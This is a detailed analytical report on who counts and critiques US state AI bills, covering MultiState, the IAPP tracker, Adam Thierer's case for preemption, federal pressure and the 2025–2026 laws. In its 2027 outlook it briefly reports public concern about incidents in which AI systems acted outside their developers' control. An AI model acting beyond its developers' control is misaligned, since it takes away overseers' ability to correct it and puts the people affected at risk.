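# Who Tracks and Critiques US State AI Legislation: MultiState.ai, the IAPP, Adam Thierer and Dean Ball

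## MultiState.ai and the count of more than 1,000 state AI bills

State legislatures write most of the law on artificial intelligence in the United States, because Congress has passed no general statute on it. A legislator introduces a state bill by filing it in one chamber. A committee considers it, each chamber votes on it (every state but Nebraska has two), and the governor signs or vetoes it if it passes. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a public tracker of state AI bills, reports that on average less than 15% of bills become law.

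Most states hold two-year sessions that begin in odd-numbered years. Of the 44 states that entered the second year of a session in 2026, 23 let unfinished bills carry over from 2025. In the other 21, those bills died, and sponsors had to refile any they still wanted to pass.

State laws on one subject form a patchwork when they differ enough to impose separate duties on a company that operates nationwide. To fix this, companies usually ask for federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Preemption requires an act of Congress or a regulation based on one. An executive order is not enough, since it is what MultiState (2025) called "essentially a memo" to federal agencies.

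Federal policymakers have tried several ways to limit state AI laws. In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to their budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws ["limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating"](#) AI.

MultiState wrote at the time that the proposed federal moratorium targeted a "perceived 'patchwork'" of state laws. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*, supporters also wanted to give Congress time to write a national framework. Seventeen Republican governors asked for the moratorium's removal, and the Senate struck it 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025.

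An attempt to use the annual defense bill failed later that year. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, which The Next Web (2026) counts as the first part of a wider campaign against state AI rules. The order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. In March 2026 the White House published a framework urging Congress to preempt unduly burdensome state AI laws but, according to the National Law Review, to leave states free to enforce their general laws against AI developers. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that proposed three years of preemption. Fortune (2026) reported "withering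 criticism" of the draft from key members of both parties. Congress had still not preempted state AI law when Democrats made large gains in the November 2026 midterm elections.

### The firm behind the tracker

Supporters of preemption have consistently relied on the count of more than 1,000 state AI bills in a single year. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, cited "1,200" bills and spoke of fifty states going in fifty directions. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, also uses the total.

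The number comes from MultiState, a state and local government relations firm in Arlington, Virginia, that earns money by helping organisations follow and influence the bills it counts. Its job advertisement *Manager / Director, Strategic Government Relations* lists Fortune 500 companies, trade associations and nonprofits as clients. The firm sells them legislative tracking and advocacy campaigns, and MultiState's *State Government Affairs* advertises access to lobbyists in every state.

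Bill Kramer, MultiState's vice president and counsel, launched the firm's AI policy site, MultiState.ai. According to MultiState's page *Bill Kramer*, he joined in 2011, oversees the firm's research services and earlier set up a similar tracker for state responses to COVID-19. He was also deputy executive director of the association of state chambers of commerce. Max Rieper, director and counsel for technology and privacy policy, does much of the underlying AI work. According to MultiState, he has been with the firm for two decades and once evaluated state programs for the Kansas Legislature.

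Anyone can read the yearly totals, a state-by-state bill map, some longer reports and a shortened weekly newsletter. The full newsletter, the summaries of each state's laws, the dashboard and the quarterly webinars require a subscription to MultiState.ai+, which MultiState priced at $6,000 for 2025 for up to five people. MultiState also offers a higher tier of service for individual clients. In *Track Artificial Intelligence legislation in real time*, it promises them a dedicated policy expert and a custom summary of every version of every bill.

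MultiState sells bill tracking and has lobbyists in every state, so it has some reason to prefer a large total and to want states to keep legislating. These interests don't show that the count is wrong. MultiState also published the breakdown that opponents of preemption now use to challenge the number, which is a point in its favour.

### What goes into the total

MultiState's analysts track hundreds of thousands of bills for hundreds of clients, each with its own reason to care about AI, and sort the AI-related ones into dozens of subtopics. The public total covers all those interests, and MultiState did not design it to measure regulation. It therefore includes study committees and budget items for AI education or investment, as well as bills on autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and generative AI.

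MultiState's count also includes bills that limit regulation. "Right to compute" bills protect the use of computing from government restriction, and regulatory sandbox bills let companies test products under relaxed rules. Montana enacted the first right-to-compute law in 2025. Anyone who uses the total to measure how eager states are to regulate AI is counting Montana's bill as a sign of that eagerness, even though it limits regulation.

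Companion bills also raise the total. Legislators in New York and several other states often file matching bills in both chambers to produce one law. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) explains that the firm listed New York's paired bills separately among introduced bills but merged them among enacted ones. New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most capable AI models, therefore counts as two introductions and one enactment. This makes the share of bills enacted look a little lower than the share of proposals enacted.

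Two-year sessions make it harder to separate one year's bills from the next. Virginia and New Jersey ran theirs from 2024 to 2025, so MultiState's 2025 list of enacted laws includes two Virginia bills that the governor signed in 2024.

Under those rules, MultiState counted fewer than 200 bills in 2023 and 635 in 2024, 99 of which became law. In 2025 lawmakers in all fifty states introduced 1,208 bills. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* lists 144 of them as enacted, and the public tracker lists 145. From 2024 to 2025, introductions rose by 90% and enactments by about 45%, so the share of bills that became law fell from roughly 16% to 12%. Sources that quote 1,136 bills and 136 laws are using the November 2025 report, which was written while seven states were still in session.

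In March 2026, MultiState's newsletter described state AI legislation as still trending upward. By the time most sessions had ended, *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, put the year's total at more than 1,500 bills in 45 states. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, so nearly every legislature that met had AI bills before it.

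### What the 2025 laws require

MultiState sorted the state AI laws enacted in 2025 by what they require and who must comply, first in November and again at the end of the year.

| Type of law | November 2025 | Year-end |
|---|---|---|
| No mandate | 26 | 27 |
| Mandates on government use only | 19 | 22 |
| Deepfakes ("conduct-level regulation") | 65 | 67 |
| Mandates on private developers or deployers | 26 | 28 |
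| Total | 136 | 144 |

The first group includes a Mississippi law on an AI study task force, and the second includes a California law that requires police to disclose when they used AI to write a report.

MultiState's third label, "conduct-level regulation," covers laws that punish or prohibit a particular misuse of an AI tool, and MultiState calls deepfakes the most popular version of this. But it attaches the figure of 67 to deepfakes alone, and the four groups already add up to 144. Either every conduct law of the year dealt with deepfakes, or the 67 includes a few that did not.

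The last group matters most to companies. A developer builds an AI system, and a deployer uses one in its business. Of the 26 laws in the November list, 15 place narrow duties on deployers, limited to one field such as healthcare or food delivery, and six place narrow duties on developers, mostly over chatbots. Only five are broad:

- California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to publish a safety framework and report on catastrophic risks.
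- California's AB 853 requires platforms that host generative AI systems to refuse those that lack hidden labels on their output, starting in 2027.
- California's AB 316 stops a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.
- Texas's HB 149 bans a few uses, such as encouraging self-harm or intentionally discriminating against a protected group.
- Utah's SB 332 extends the life of an existing law under which some professionals must disclose that a customer is dealing with AI.

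The RAISE Act joined them in December. That makes at least six broad laws, or about one for every 200 bills introduced.

The 28 are not sharply separated from the other laws. MultiState's deepfake group includes a Texas law that gives AI apps and websites 72 hours to remove a sexual deepfake after a reasonable request, which is clearly a duty on a business. The private-sector list, meanwhile, includes an Oregon law that bars anything other than a human from using nursing titles. Reclassifying a few laws would not change the overall picture much.

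Some of MultiState's statements are less reliable than its lists. *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) puts the share of laws without a private-sector mandate at 69%, but 110 out of 136 is 81%. It also calls all 26 mandates broad, although the report it introduces classifies 21 of them as narrow.

The Institute for Family Studies (2026) thinks the breakdown defeats the argument from 1,000 bills, and answered Sacks with MultiState's own figures. The breakdown does rebut the claim that states have passed a thousand AI regulations. But MultiState sorted only the laws that passed, not all 1,208 bills, and companies also worry about what might pass next year. There is only partial evidence on that point. MultiState saw about a dozen bills in 2025 that would have placed broad duties on deployers, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025), using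 a narrower method, found 210 bills that could affect private companies at all.

A small number of laws can also create a patchwork. Maryland, Nebraska and Texas all passed laws in 2025 on AI in utilization review, the process by which insurers decide whether care is medically necessary. Maryland and Nebraska stop insurers from denying care solely on an algorithm's output. Texas does not let an automated system make an adverse decision at all. An insurer in all three states has three laws to follow, though it could probably satisfy them with one policy of human review. Republicans who favour preemption also argue that California is big enough for its law to become a national standard by itself, and that argument does not depend on how many bills there are.

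### Federal pressure in 2026

When Trump signed the December order, MultiState did not "anticipate much immediate effect". It considered all three of the order's main tools legally shaky, and it thought state lawmakers might even become bolder in an election year.

MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), volume 93 of the newsletter, described three tactics: preemption in Congress, the executive order, and direct pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. By March 2026, the firm was reporting that the order's threat to broadband funds had influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills, even though it was not yet officially known which laws would put money at risk. The Commerce Department had missed its 90-day deadline to name the laws it considered onerous. S&P Global put the broadband program at $42.45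 billion, with roughly half going to building networks, and the order targeted the rest.

The pressure on Republican states was more direct. In Tennessee, Senator Ken Yager promoted a bill to regulate both frontier models and companion chatbots, which are built to form emotional relationships with users. Two weeks later, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, he backed an amendment that removed the part on frontier models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) independently reported that Yager told a committee the bill "was amended at the suggestion of the White House". In Missouri, opponents of an AI liability bill warned that the state could lose $900 million in broadband funds.

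MultiState's tone changed in September, when Volume 111, as summarised in its *Weekly Updates*, called the federal threats ineffective, "with Commerce missing deadlines and no lawsuits filed". But the same summary blames federal pressure and industry opposition for a stall in state legislation early in the year. The two statements are consistent only if "threats" means the formal legal tools and excludes the phone calls.

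The remark about lawsuits is true only in the narrow sense that the federal government joined a lawsuit rather than starting one. In April the Justice Department moved to intervene in a case that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against Colorado's 2024 AI Act, a law meant to prevent biased automated decisions about people. The department argued that the law violates the Equal Protection Clause, partly because it makes companies guard against unintentional differences in outcome by race or sex. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) added that Colorado's law was the only state AI law the December order had named, and that Commerce's list had been due on March 11.

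The Justice Department's intervention did have some effect. After it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on the company's request for a preliminary injunction. In May the Colorado Senate voted 34 to 1 for a rewrite that dropped the "algorithmic discrimination" requirements and kept transparency duties. The intervention probably didn't prompt the rewrite, because a working group that Colorado's governor had set up the previous autumn published its proposal in March, a month before the Justice Department intervened.

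Fortune saw no sign by mid-June that the White House had withheld any broadband money. The threat's effect across the country is hard to find in data from the NYU Center on Technology Policy. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 29 states had enacted AI laws by July 1, against 39 a year earlier, though the number of laws fell only from 121 to 109. If fear for broadband funds explained the drop, states with more money at stake should have held back more. The states without new AI laws had an average of $921 million in broadband funding, and the states with them $742 million, but California accounted for that gap. Counting it among the states with new laws, where it has belonged since September, reverses the order, to $780 million and $874 million. Party control explained little too, since 61% of the states under full Republican control had enacted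 AI laws and 69% of those under full Democratic control.

The best evidence for federal influence therefore comes from individual bills, especially Tennessee's, whose sponsor named the White House himself. A general chilling effect is possible, but a half-year count is too early to establish one, since ten of the 21 states without new laws were still in session in July.

### Expectations for 2027

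MultiState expects state regulation to pick up again in 2027. In volume 111, it cited congressional inaction and public concern about data centers and about incidents in which AI systems acted outside their developers' control. It also noted that Leading the Future, a political action committee, had raised over $100 million but failed to defeat candidates who favour regulation.

The November elections strengthened that forecast. Democrats flipped more than 500 legislative seats and gained six trifectas, meaning control of the governorship and both chambers. Volume 116 predicts stronger AI safety laws in California, New Mexico, Oregon, Massachusetts and Maryland, and describes Republicans as more likely to pursue child protection. Nine winning candidates for governor had backed moratoriums on data centers.

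MultiState's forecasts deserve moderate weight. In November 2025 it correctly predicted that Colorado would scale back its AI Act before the law took effect. A month later it underestimated the executive order's effect, at least in Virginia and Tennessee.

In Texas, Democrats won the governorship and took the state House for the first time since 2002. According to volume 117, lawmakers there had filed more than 30 AI-related bills by November 20 for the session that opens on January 12, 2027. The bills cover safety oversight, incident reporting, content labels, algorithmic pricing and data center moratoriums. Texas is one of four states that held no regular legislative session in 2026. All four will add bills to the 2027 total, so the count could well set another record even if the average number of AI bills per legislature in session does not rise.

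## The IAPP tracker and why narrower counts find only dozens of bills

The smallest of the widely quoted totals for 2025 comes from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which serves people who run privacy and AI governance programs in organisations. Winters and Weiland (2025), in *Debunking The Deregulators*, found 56 bills on the IAPP's tracker in July 2025, six of which had passed. MultiState counted 1,208 bills for the full year.

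The IAPP launched its *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* in May 2024, crediting David Botero, a research fellow, and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, who heads the association's Washington office. Zweifel-Keegan wrote the association's review of the 2025 session with another fellow, Richard Sentinella, and its review of the 2026 session with Botero. Their readers mostly want to know which duties may be coming, and can claim continuing-education credit for using the tracker. More regulation means more work for the IAPP's members, so the association has no obvious reason to keep the total low.

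### The rule and the chart

The IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026*, dated March 3, 2026, lists bills that apply across industries and explicitly cover private organisations. It leaves out bills that cover only government, create a task force or advisory council, or apply to only one sector, such as employment. The IAPP concedes that sectoral laws have "important implications for a broad set of businesses".

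The IAPP is less clear about how broad a bill has to be. To explain which AI laws it considers broadly applicable, it refers readers to a note on the word "comprehensive" that it wrote for privacy bills. The note discusses Florida's Digital Bill of Rights and Washington's My Health My Data Act as hard cases, and treats a law as narrow if its thresholds cover only a handful of companies in practice. That test would exclude California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which bind only large developers of frontier models, yet both are on the chart. The IAPP evidently doesn't apply the note to AI bills, so the compilers are left to rely on the short inclusion rule and their own judgement.

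Each bill has a row with its legislative stage, a scope code and twelve columns for possible duties. The columns fall into four groups: governance (such as risk assessments and staff training), transparency (such as labels on AI systems), assurance (such as third-party review) and individual rights (such as appeals against automated decisions). A number in a column shows who bears the duty.

| Code | Meaning |
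|---|---|
| A | AI systems in general |
| F | Foundation, frontier or general-purpose models only |
| D | Automated decision-making systems only |
| G | Generative AI or synthetic content only |
| * | Only AI systems trained on personal data |
| 1 | Duty on deployers |
| 2 | Duty on developers |
| 3 | Duty on distributors, including integrators and importers |

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, for instance, has scope D and entries in eight of the twelve columns. Most of those entries apply to both deployers and developers, and the rest apply to one or the other. SB 53 has scope F and entries in three columns, all of them a 2.

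The March 2026 chart has 65 rows: eight laws, 55 active bills and two inactive ones. Nine of the rows pair companion bills, which MultiState would list separately when they were introduced. Most of the bills are also less general than "cross-sectoral" suggests. Only 14 rows are marked "A", and about a third apply only to generative AI.

The IAPP warns that marks in the same column of its chart do not imply identical obligations. Sentinella and Zweifel-Keegan, in the IAPP's 2025 review, add that the chart marks voluntary measures the same way as mandatory ones. Many bills, for example, don't require a risk-management program but protect a company from liability if it adopts one. Where a bill sets separate rules for several technologies, the chart also doesn't show which rule applies to which technology. It therefore can't settle whether two states' laws conflict, which is what a company worried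 about a patchwork most needs to know.

### The 2025 counts side by side

Several other organisations counted state AI bills in 2025. Winters and Weiland used a database from the Vanderbilt AI Law Lab, which draws mainly on the bill-tracking service LegiScan. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves state lawmakers and their staff, keeps a list that also covers Washington, D.C., and US territories. The Transparency Coalition (2025) tracked bills in 45 states, and PYMNTS (2025) reported a count by the Brookings Institution, a think tank.

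| Tracker | Date in 2025 | What it includes | Bills | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Full year | Anything AI-related that matters to its clients | 1,208 | 144 |
| Vanderbilt | August 11 | AI bills active in 2025 | 1,065 | 219 |
| NCSL | July | AI-related bills, including territories | 1,033 | About 100 |
| Transparency Coalition | Late October | AI-related bills | Nearly 600 | 73 |
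| Brookings | First half | AI-related measures | 260 | 22 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | October | Bills that could affect private companies | 210 | 20, nine of them unsigned |
| IAPP | July | Cross-sectoral bills on private organisations | 56 | 6, mostly from 2024 |

The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, uses a scope between the two extremes. Its report *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) excludes bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal law, and bills on subjects such as elections, housing and agriculture. It includes single-sector bills, which the IAPP drops, and bills on government use of AI that would affect private vendors.

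The report's 20 "enacted" bills include nine that had passed both chambers but still needed a governor's signature. The 20 exclude laws that deal only with government use, but the 210 include such bills. About 160 of the 210 would put obligations on industry. If governors had signed all nine, about 12.5% of those 160 would have become law, compared with the 9% the report gives. That is close to MultiState's 12% for all AI bills, so there is little sign here that bills binding companies fail more often than the rest.

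Counts of "private-sector" bills vary widely even when they come from the same list. Gluck and colleagues sorted the NCSL's 1,033 bills by topic and put 10.5%, or about 108, under private-sector use. They also judged that 295 would set obligations on industry, a higher number because bills on health or housing can bind companies too. (Their chart of obligations adds up to only 980 bills, and they don't explain the missing 53.) PYMNTS, citing an NCSL official, put the number aimed at the private sector at about 450. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, cite 589, also from the NCSL. That figure may include bills from later in the year, but timing alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold range.

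The IAPP's figure of six laws also needs correcting. The IAPP's October 2025 list has seven, including SB 53, which California enacted after July. The other six are almost certainly the ones Winters and Weiland counted. Four of those date from 2024: Colorado's AI Act, Utah's AI Policy Act and two California laws on generative AI. Only Texas's HB 149 and Utah's SB 226 were from 2025. SB 53 and the RAISE Act brought the IAPP's total for 2025 to four.

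Three of those four laws are also among MultiState's six broad laws from 2025. The fourth, SB 226, is only on the IAPP's list and limits Utah's disclosure duty to high-risk conversations with AI. MultiState's other three are California's AB 316, which removes a legal defence and so fits none of the IAPP's columns, and two laws that amend or extend older ones already on the IAPP's chart. Narrow counts also depend on judgement, though a disagreement over a few laws matters less than one over hundreds of bills.

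### Why the totals of enacted laws differ

Trackers agree no more on the number of laws than on the number of bills, even though signatures are public. For the first half of 2025, Brookings found 22 laws and the NYU Center on Technology Policy found 121.

The strangest gap is between Vanderbilt's count of 219 laws and MultiState's 144. Vanderbilt found more laws even though its count stopped in August, while MultiState's ran to the end of the year and started with 143 more bills. Unless Vanderbilt listed some laws twice, at least 75 of its laws are missing from MultiState's list.

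The most likely explanation is that Vanderbilt's database contains more laws that mention AI incidentally. Winters and Weiland describe it as including "everything", and a state budget with one line on AI software will usually pass because the state needs a budget. Including such bills would raise both the number of laws and the success rate, which was 21% for Vanderbilt. This is a guess, and checking it would require comparing the two lists law by law. A tracker could avoid the problem as the University of Denver's *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker* does, by separating "core" bills, whose main subject is AI, from "adjacent" ones, in which AI is a tool within another policy field.

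### Adler's breakdown of the 1,000 bills

During the moratorium fight, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, asked in *Has anyone done a breakdown of the various state-level AI bills* how many of the 1,000 bills were distinct, how central AI was to them, how hard they would be to comply with and how many had passed. He then went through the bills himself and reviewed other people's analyses.

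Adler concluded that roughly 40% of the bills weren't really about AI. Of the rest, roughly 90% imposed no specific requirements on AI developers, and some helped the industry. About 80% of state bills fail. He would be surprised if more than 40 or so proposals in a given year mattered for the development of frontier models.

Out of 1,000 bills, Adler's first two percentages imply that about 60 would bind developers, and his third implies about 12 laws. As a rough check, MultiState's November 2025 breakdown lists six narrow laws on developers and five broad laws, so at most 11 bind developers. The percentages are rounded and the close match is partly luck, but his estimate is about the right size.

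Adler's count of 60 bills is close to the IAPP's 56, but mostly by coincidence. Adler looked for duties on developers, whereas the IAPP also includes duties on deployers and leaves out sectoral bills. A hospital or an insurer that buys AI systems could be subject to many of the bills that Adler discarded.

### Four laws under three rules

Four measures from 2025 show how the rules work: California's SB 53, Mississippi's task-force law (SB 2426), Arkansas's HB 1877 on computer-generated sexual images of children, and Illinois's HB 1806, which restricts the use of AI in therapy.

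| Measure | MultiState | Future of Privacy Forum | IAPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Counts | Counts, under frontier models | Counts, scope F |
| Arkansas HB 1877 | Counts, as a deepfake measure | Leaves out, as criminal law | Leaves out, as issue-specific |
| Mississippi SB 2426 | Counts, as a law with no mandate | Unclear | Leaves out, as a task force |
| Illinois HB 1806 | Counts | Counts, under health | Leaves out, as sectoral |

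MultiState's rule therefore gives a count of four bills, and the IAPP's gives one. The Future of Privacy Forum's gives two or three, because Gluck and colleagues say they exclude bills that establish task forces but put 7.5% of their bills in that category.

Each of these answers suits its intended audience. A lobbying firm with clients in every industry needs all four measures. A compliance officer designing one AI program for a large company can start with SB 53 and look up the rest by industry. But a startup that sells a therapy chatbot would find nothing about HB 1806 on the IAPP's chart, although that law affects the startup far more than SB 53 does.

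MultiState's total overstates the patchwork of state AI laws, as its own breakdown of the 2025 laws showed. The IAPP's total understates it, because companies can face separate duties within a single sector, as insurers do in Maryland, Nebraska and Texas. The best single figure for 2025 is probably the 295 bills that Gluck and colleagues found would set obligations on industry, though it counts proposals, most of which failed.

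### The 2026 session

The IAPP tracker's omissions mattered more in 2026. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan called the session the busiest yet for AI proposals but found cross-sectoral, omnibus bills even rarer than before. Lawmakers instead wrote separate bills on chatbots, health care, employment and personalised pricing. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan acknowledge that the tracker misses many of these.

Chatbots drew the most attention. Early in the year, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan counted more than 60 chatbot-focused bills in 30 states, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) later put the number at nearly 100. By September, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). Only one of those laws, Connecticut's SB 5, appeared on the IAPP's March chart. California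 and New York enacted theirs in 2025, so the chart's date doesn't explain their absence.

The twelve laws share themes, including disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, safeguards for minors and procedures for users in crisis. But Tobey and colleagues found significant differences in the products the laws cover and the duties they impose. These differences are much closer to the patchwork that companies complain about than anything in the count of 1,000 bills, and a critic who relied on the IAPP's 56 would miss nearly all of them.

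The tracker covers frontier models better. State approaches to these models converged at first. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on condition that lawmakers amend it to nearly match California's SB 53, which Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call "the Sacramento effect". Massachusetts's S 2630 copied the California text. Bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah went further by adding plans to protect children, and bills in Illinois and Michigan called for outside auditors.

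Illinois then passed SB 315. In *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*, Duball and White (2026) thought it might be the strictest frontier AI law in the country because it requires an annual third-party audit. The March chart listed twelve Illinois bills, several on the same subject, but not SB 315, which shows why a mid-session chart is a poor guide to which bill will become law.

The chart's fullest entry for an enacted law also went out of date on May 14, when Colorado's rewrite of its AI Act became law, according to *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The IAPP's *Navigating the State AI Landscape* (2026), a session description for its spring conference, had already said that the wave of regulation expected after Colorado's law "has not materialized". This is consistent with the busy year Botero and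 Zweifel-Keegan describe, because the wave expected in 2024 was of broad laws like Colorado's.

The IAPP takes no side on federal preemption in these publications. It says its chart conveys no editorial or policy position. Sentinella and Zweifel-Keegan reported that some policymakers in Washington feared a patchwork of state laws, but didn't endorse that concern. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan expect states to keep diverging but don't say whether Congress should stop them. However, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, warned in its December review of the same session that inconsistent state laws raise compliance costs, and called for "a consistent national approach" (CCIA, 2026).

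## Adam Thierer's case for a national framework

Adam Thierer, a resident senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, used the number of state AI bills to argue for federal preemption. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (Thierer, 2025), which he sent to a House working group in April 2025, he describes R Street's mission as promoting "free markets and limited, effective government". R Street is a tax-exempt charity, and federal law doesn't require it to disclose its donors to the public.

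In his comments, testimony and essays, Thierer cites a running total of state AI bills, picks out a few he considers dangerous and asks Congress to step in. He doesn't track the bills himself. In 2025 he often worked with Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas. Their best-known joint piece, *1,000 AI Bills*, ran in the legal publication Lawfare on May 9, 2025, shortly before House Republicans put the moratorium into their budget package.

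### Where the 1,000 bills come from

Frazier and Thierer wrote that lawmakers had introduced 1,000 AI bills in just over four months, or almost eight a day. Dividing 1,000 by the 129 days to May 9 gives 7.8, which matches their rate.

The source of the 1,000 is less clear because Frazier and Thierer don't name a tracker in their text. MultiState is the most likely source, since Thierer cites its newsletter on another point in his April comments. But Frazier and Thierer say only that the "vast majority" were state bills, so the total probably includes some federal bills, which can't add to a patchwork of state laws. Counting federal bills might also explain why Thierer gives 743 bills for 2024 in his comments, 108 more than MultiState counted in the states.

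In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), Thierer told a House Judiciary subcommittee in September that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were "already pending", citing the Lawfare article in a footnote. By then most legislatures had finished for the year, so many of those bills had died or become law.

Frazier and Thierer admit that some of the bills are good. They praise studies of how state agencies use AI, Montana's right-to-compute law, and a Utah program that relaxes rules for companies that agree to develop safeguards with the state. But they say, without giving a count, that "most" of the bills try to regulate AI before any harm occurs. That claim is probably wrong, since Gluck and colleagues judged that 295 of 1,033 bills, or 29%, would set obligations on industry.

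The argument therefore depends less on the total number of bills than on two types of bill. One type regulates the safety of frontier models, as California's SB 1047 would have done if the governor hadn't vetoed it in 2024. The other tries to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as Colorado's 2024 AI Act did. Frazier and Thierer object that the second type treats developers as guilty until proven innocent, and that terms such as "reasonable care" and "consequential decisions" are vague and vary from bill to bill. They also mention that lawmakers from more than 45 states had formed a working group to agree on a uniform discrimination bill. They count this against the states, though a uniform bill is one way to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

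### Who would pay

Thierer expects compliance costs to fall hardest on small firms, because large ones can afford lawyers. He often quotes Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who signed the state's 2024 AI act while warning that a patchwork of such laws could "tamper innovation and deter competition".

At the September hearing, Frazier cited research by the startup group Engine in which changing a privacy policy cost about $6,000 in legal fees for a startup with a monthly budget of around $55,000 (transcript, House Judiciary Committee, *AI at a Crossroads*, 2025). That is a real burden, but it comes from privacy law, and nobody at the hearing offered a similar figure for a state AI law.

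Startups don't all agree, either. Bria, an AI startup, told the subcommittee that eliminating state laws would remove rules that young companies need to raise money and win customers' trust.

The small-firm argument also fits only some of the laws. Frazier and Thierer's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025), a Q&A from June, warned that frontier safety bills in New York and Illinois would weigh most on "smaller labs and startups". New York's final law binds only large developers, as does California's SB 53. The argument is much stronger against chatbot laws, or a law like Colorado's that covers companies that merely use AI to make decisions about people.

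### The RAISE Act as a test case

The Lawfare article's main example is New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill. Frazier and Thierer objected that it would make every qualifying lab undergo a yearly third-party inspection. They argued that if a handful of states passed similar laws, labs would have to find different auditors in different states, each using different metrics.

This hasn't happened so far. New York's final act closely follows SB 53 and doesn't require a yearly audit. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster identifies Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. From 2028, when those audits begin, a lab will need an auditor for Illinois but not for New York or California.

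The other two laws still differ in some ways. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). A lab can satisfy both by meeting the shorter deadline. Frazier and Thierer's prediction could still come true if more states copy Illinois and write their own audit standards, but it is out of date as a description of the RAISE Act.

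### Whether California and New York set the rules

Thierer also worries that one or two big states will regulate for everyone. "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation," he told the subcommittee. A company that can't easily build a separate product for each state will follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. Other states then can't really try lighter rules, which undermines the idea of states as laboratories. The "Sacramento effect" that Botero and Zweifel-Keegan saw in the RAISE Act is the same mechanism.

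On the day of the hearing, Winters and Weiland, writing for the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, challenged Thierer's prediction that California and New York would lead national AI policy. In their data, states that Trump won in 2024 passed 136 of the 219 AI laws (62%), and California ranked twelfth.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Trump won 31 of the 50 states, also 62%, so those states passed no more than their share of the laws. The data stop on August 11, before California's governor signed SB 53 and New York's signed the RAISE Act. Thierer was also talking about influence, which a count of laws can't measure. Four of the six broad laws on MultiState's list for 2025 came from California or New York.

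Winters and Weiland's figures are a stronger objection to Thierer's use of bill totals. States that Trump won accounted for 42% of the bills but 62% of the laws, so about 30% of their bills passed, compared with 13% elsewhere. Thierer told the subcommittee that New York was considering over 130 AI measures, which he cited as a sign of how aggressive the state was. But companion bills inflate that number, and it is a poor guide to how many laws will follow.

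Thierer fears both California's dominance and a patchwork of state laws, but the more other states copy California, the fewer conflicting duties a company faces. He can reasonably dislike both outcomes. For frontier models, the evidence so far mostly supports his fear of dominance, while for chatbots it supports his fear of a patchwork.

### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and Thierer considers AI clearly part of that commerce. Courts can already strike down a state law whose burden on interstate commerce far outweighs its local benefits. Thierer doesn't want Congress to wait for the courts, and *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) gives him good reason. In that case, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, even though most of the farms were in other states.

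Frazier told the subcommittee that AI is different because a farmer can build new pens for the California market, but training a second frontier model to suit one state is "a billion dollar undertaking". This argument would be strong against a law that dictated how to train a model, but it is much weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mainly require developers to publish documents and report incidents. Frazier called SB 53 the "least bad" state bill on AI development he had seen and liked its whistleblower protections, though he wanted them in federal law.

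Maryland state senator Katie Fry Hester and the psychologist Gary Marcus answered the constitutional claim in Lawfare ten days after Frazier and Thierer's article. Hester and Marcus (2025), in *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees*, argued that the moratorium probably violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution doesn't give to the federal government. Thierer likely has the better of this point, because the Constitution does give Congress power over interstate commerce. The rest of Hester and Marcus's case addresses a separate question, whether Congress should use that power to stop states from acting. They pointed out that twenty states had laws on deepfakes in election campaigns, and that the moratorium would have blocked those laws without replacing them.

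### The 1998 model and what states would keep

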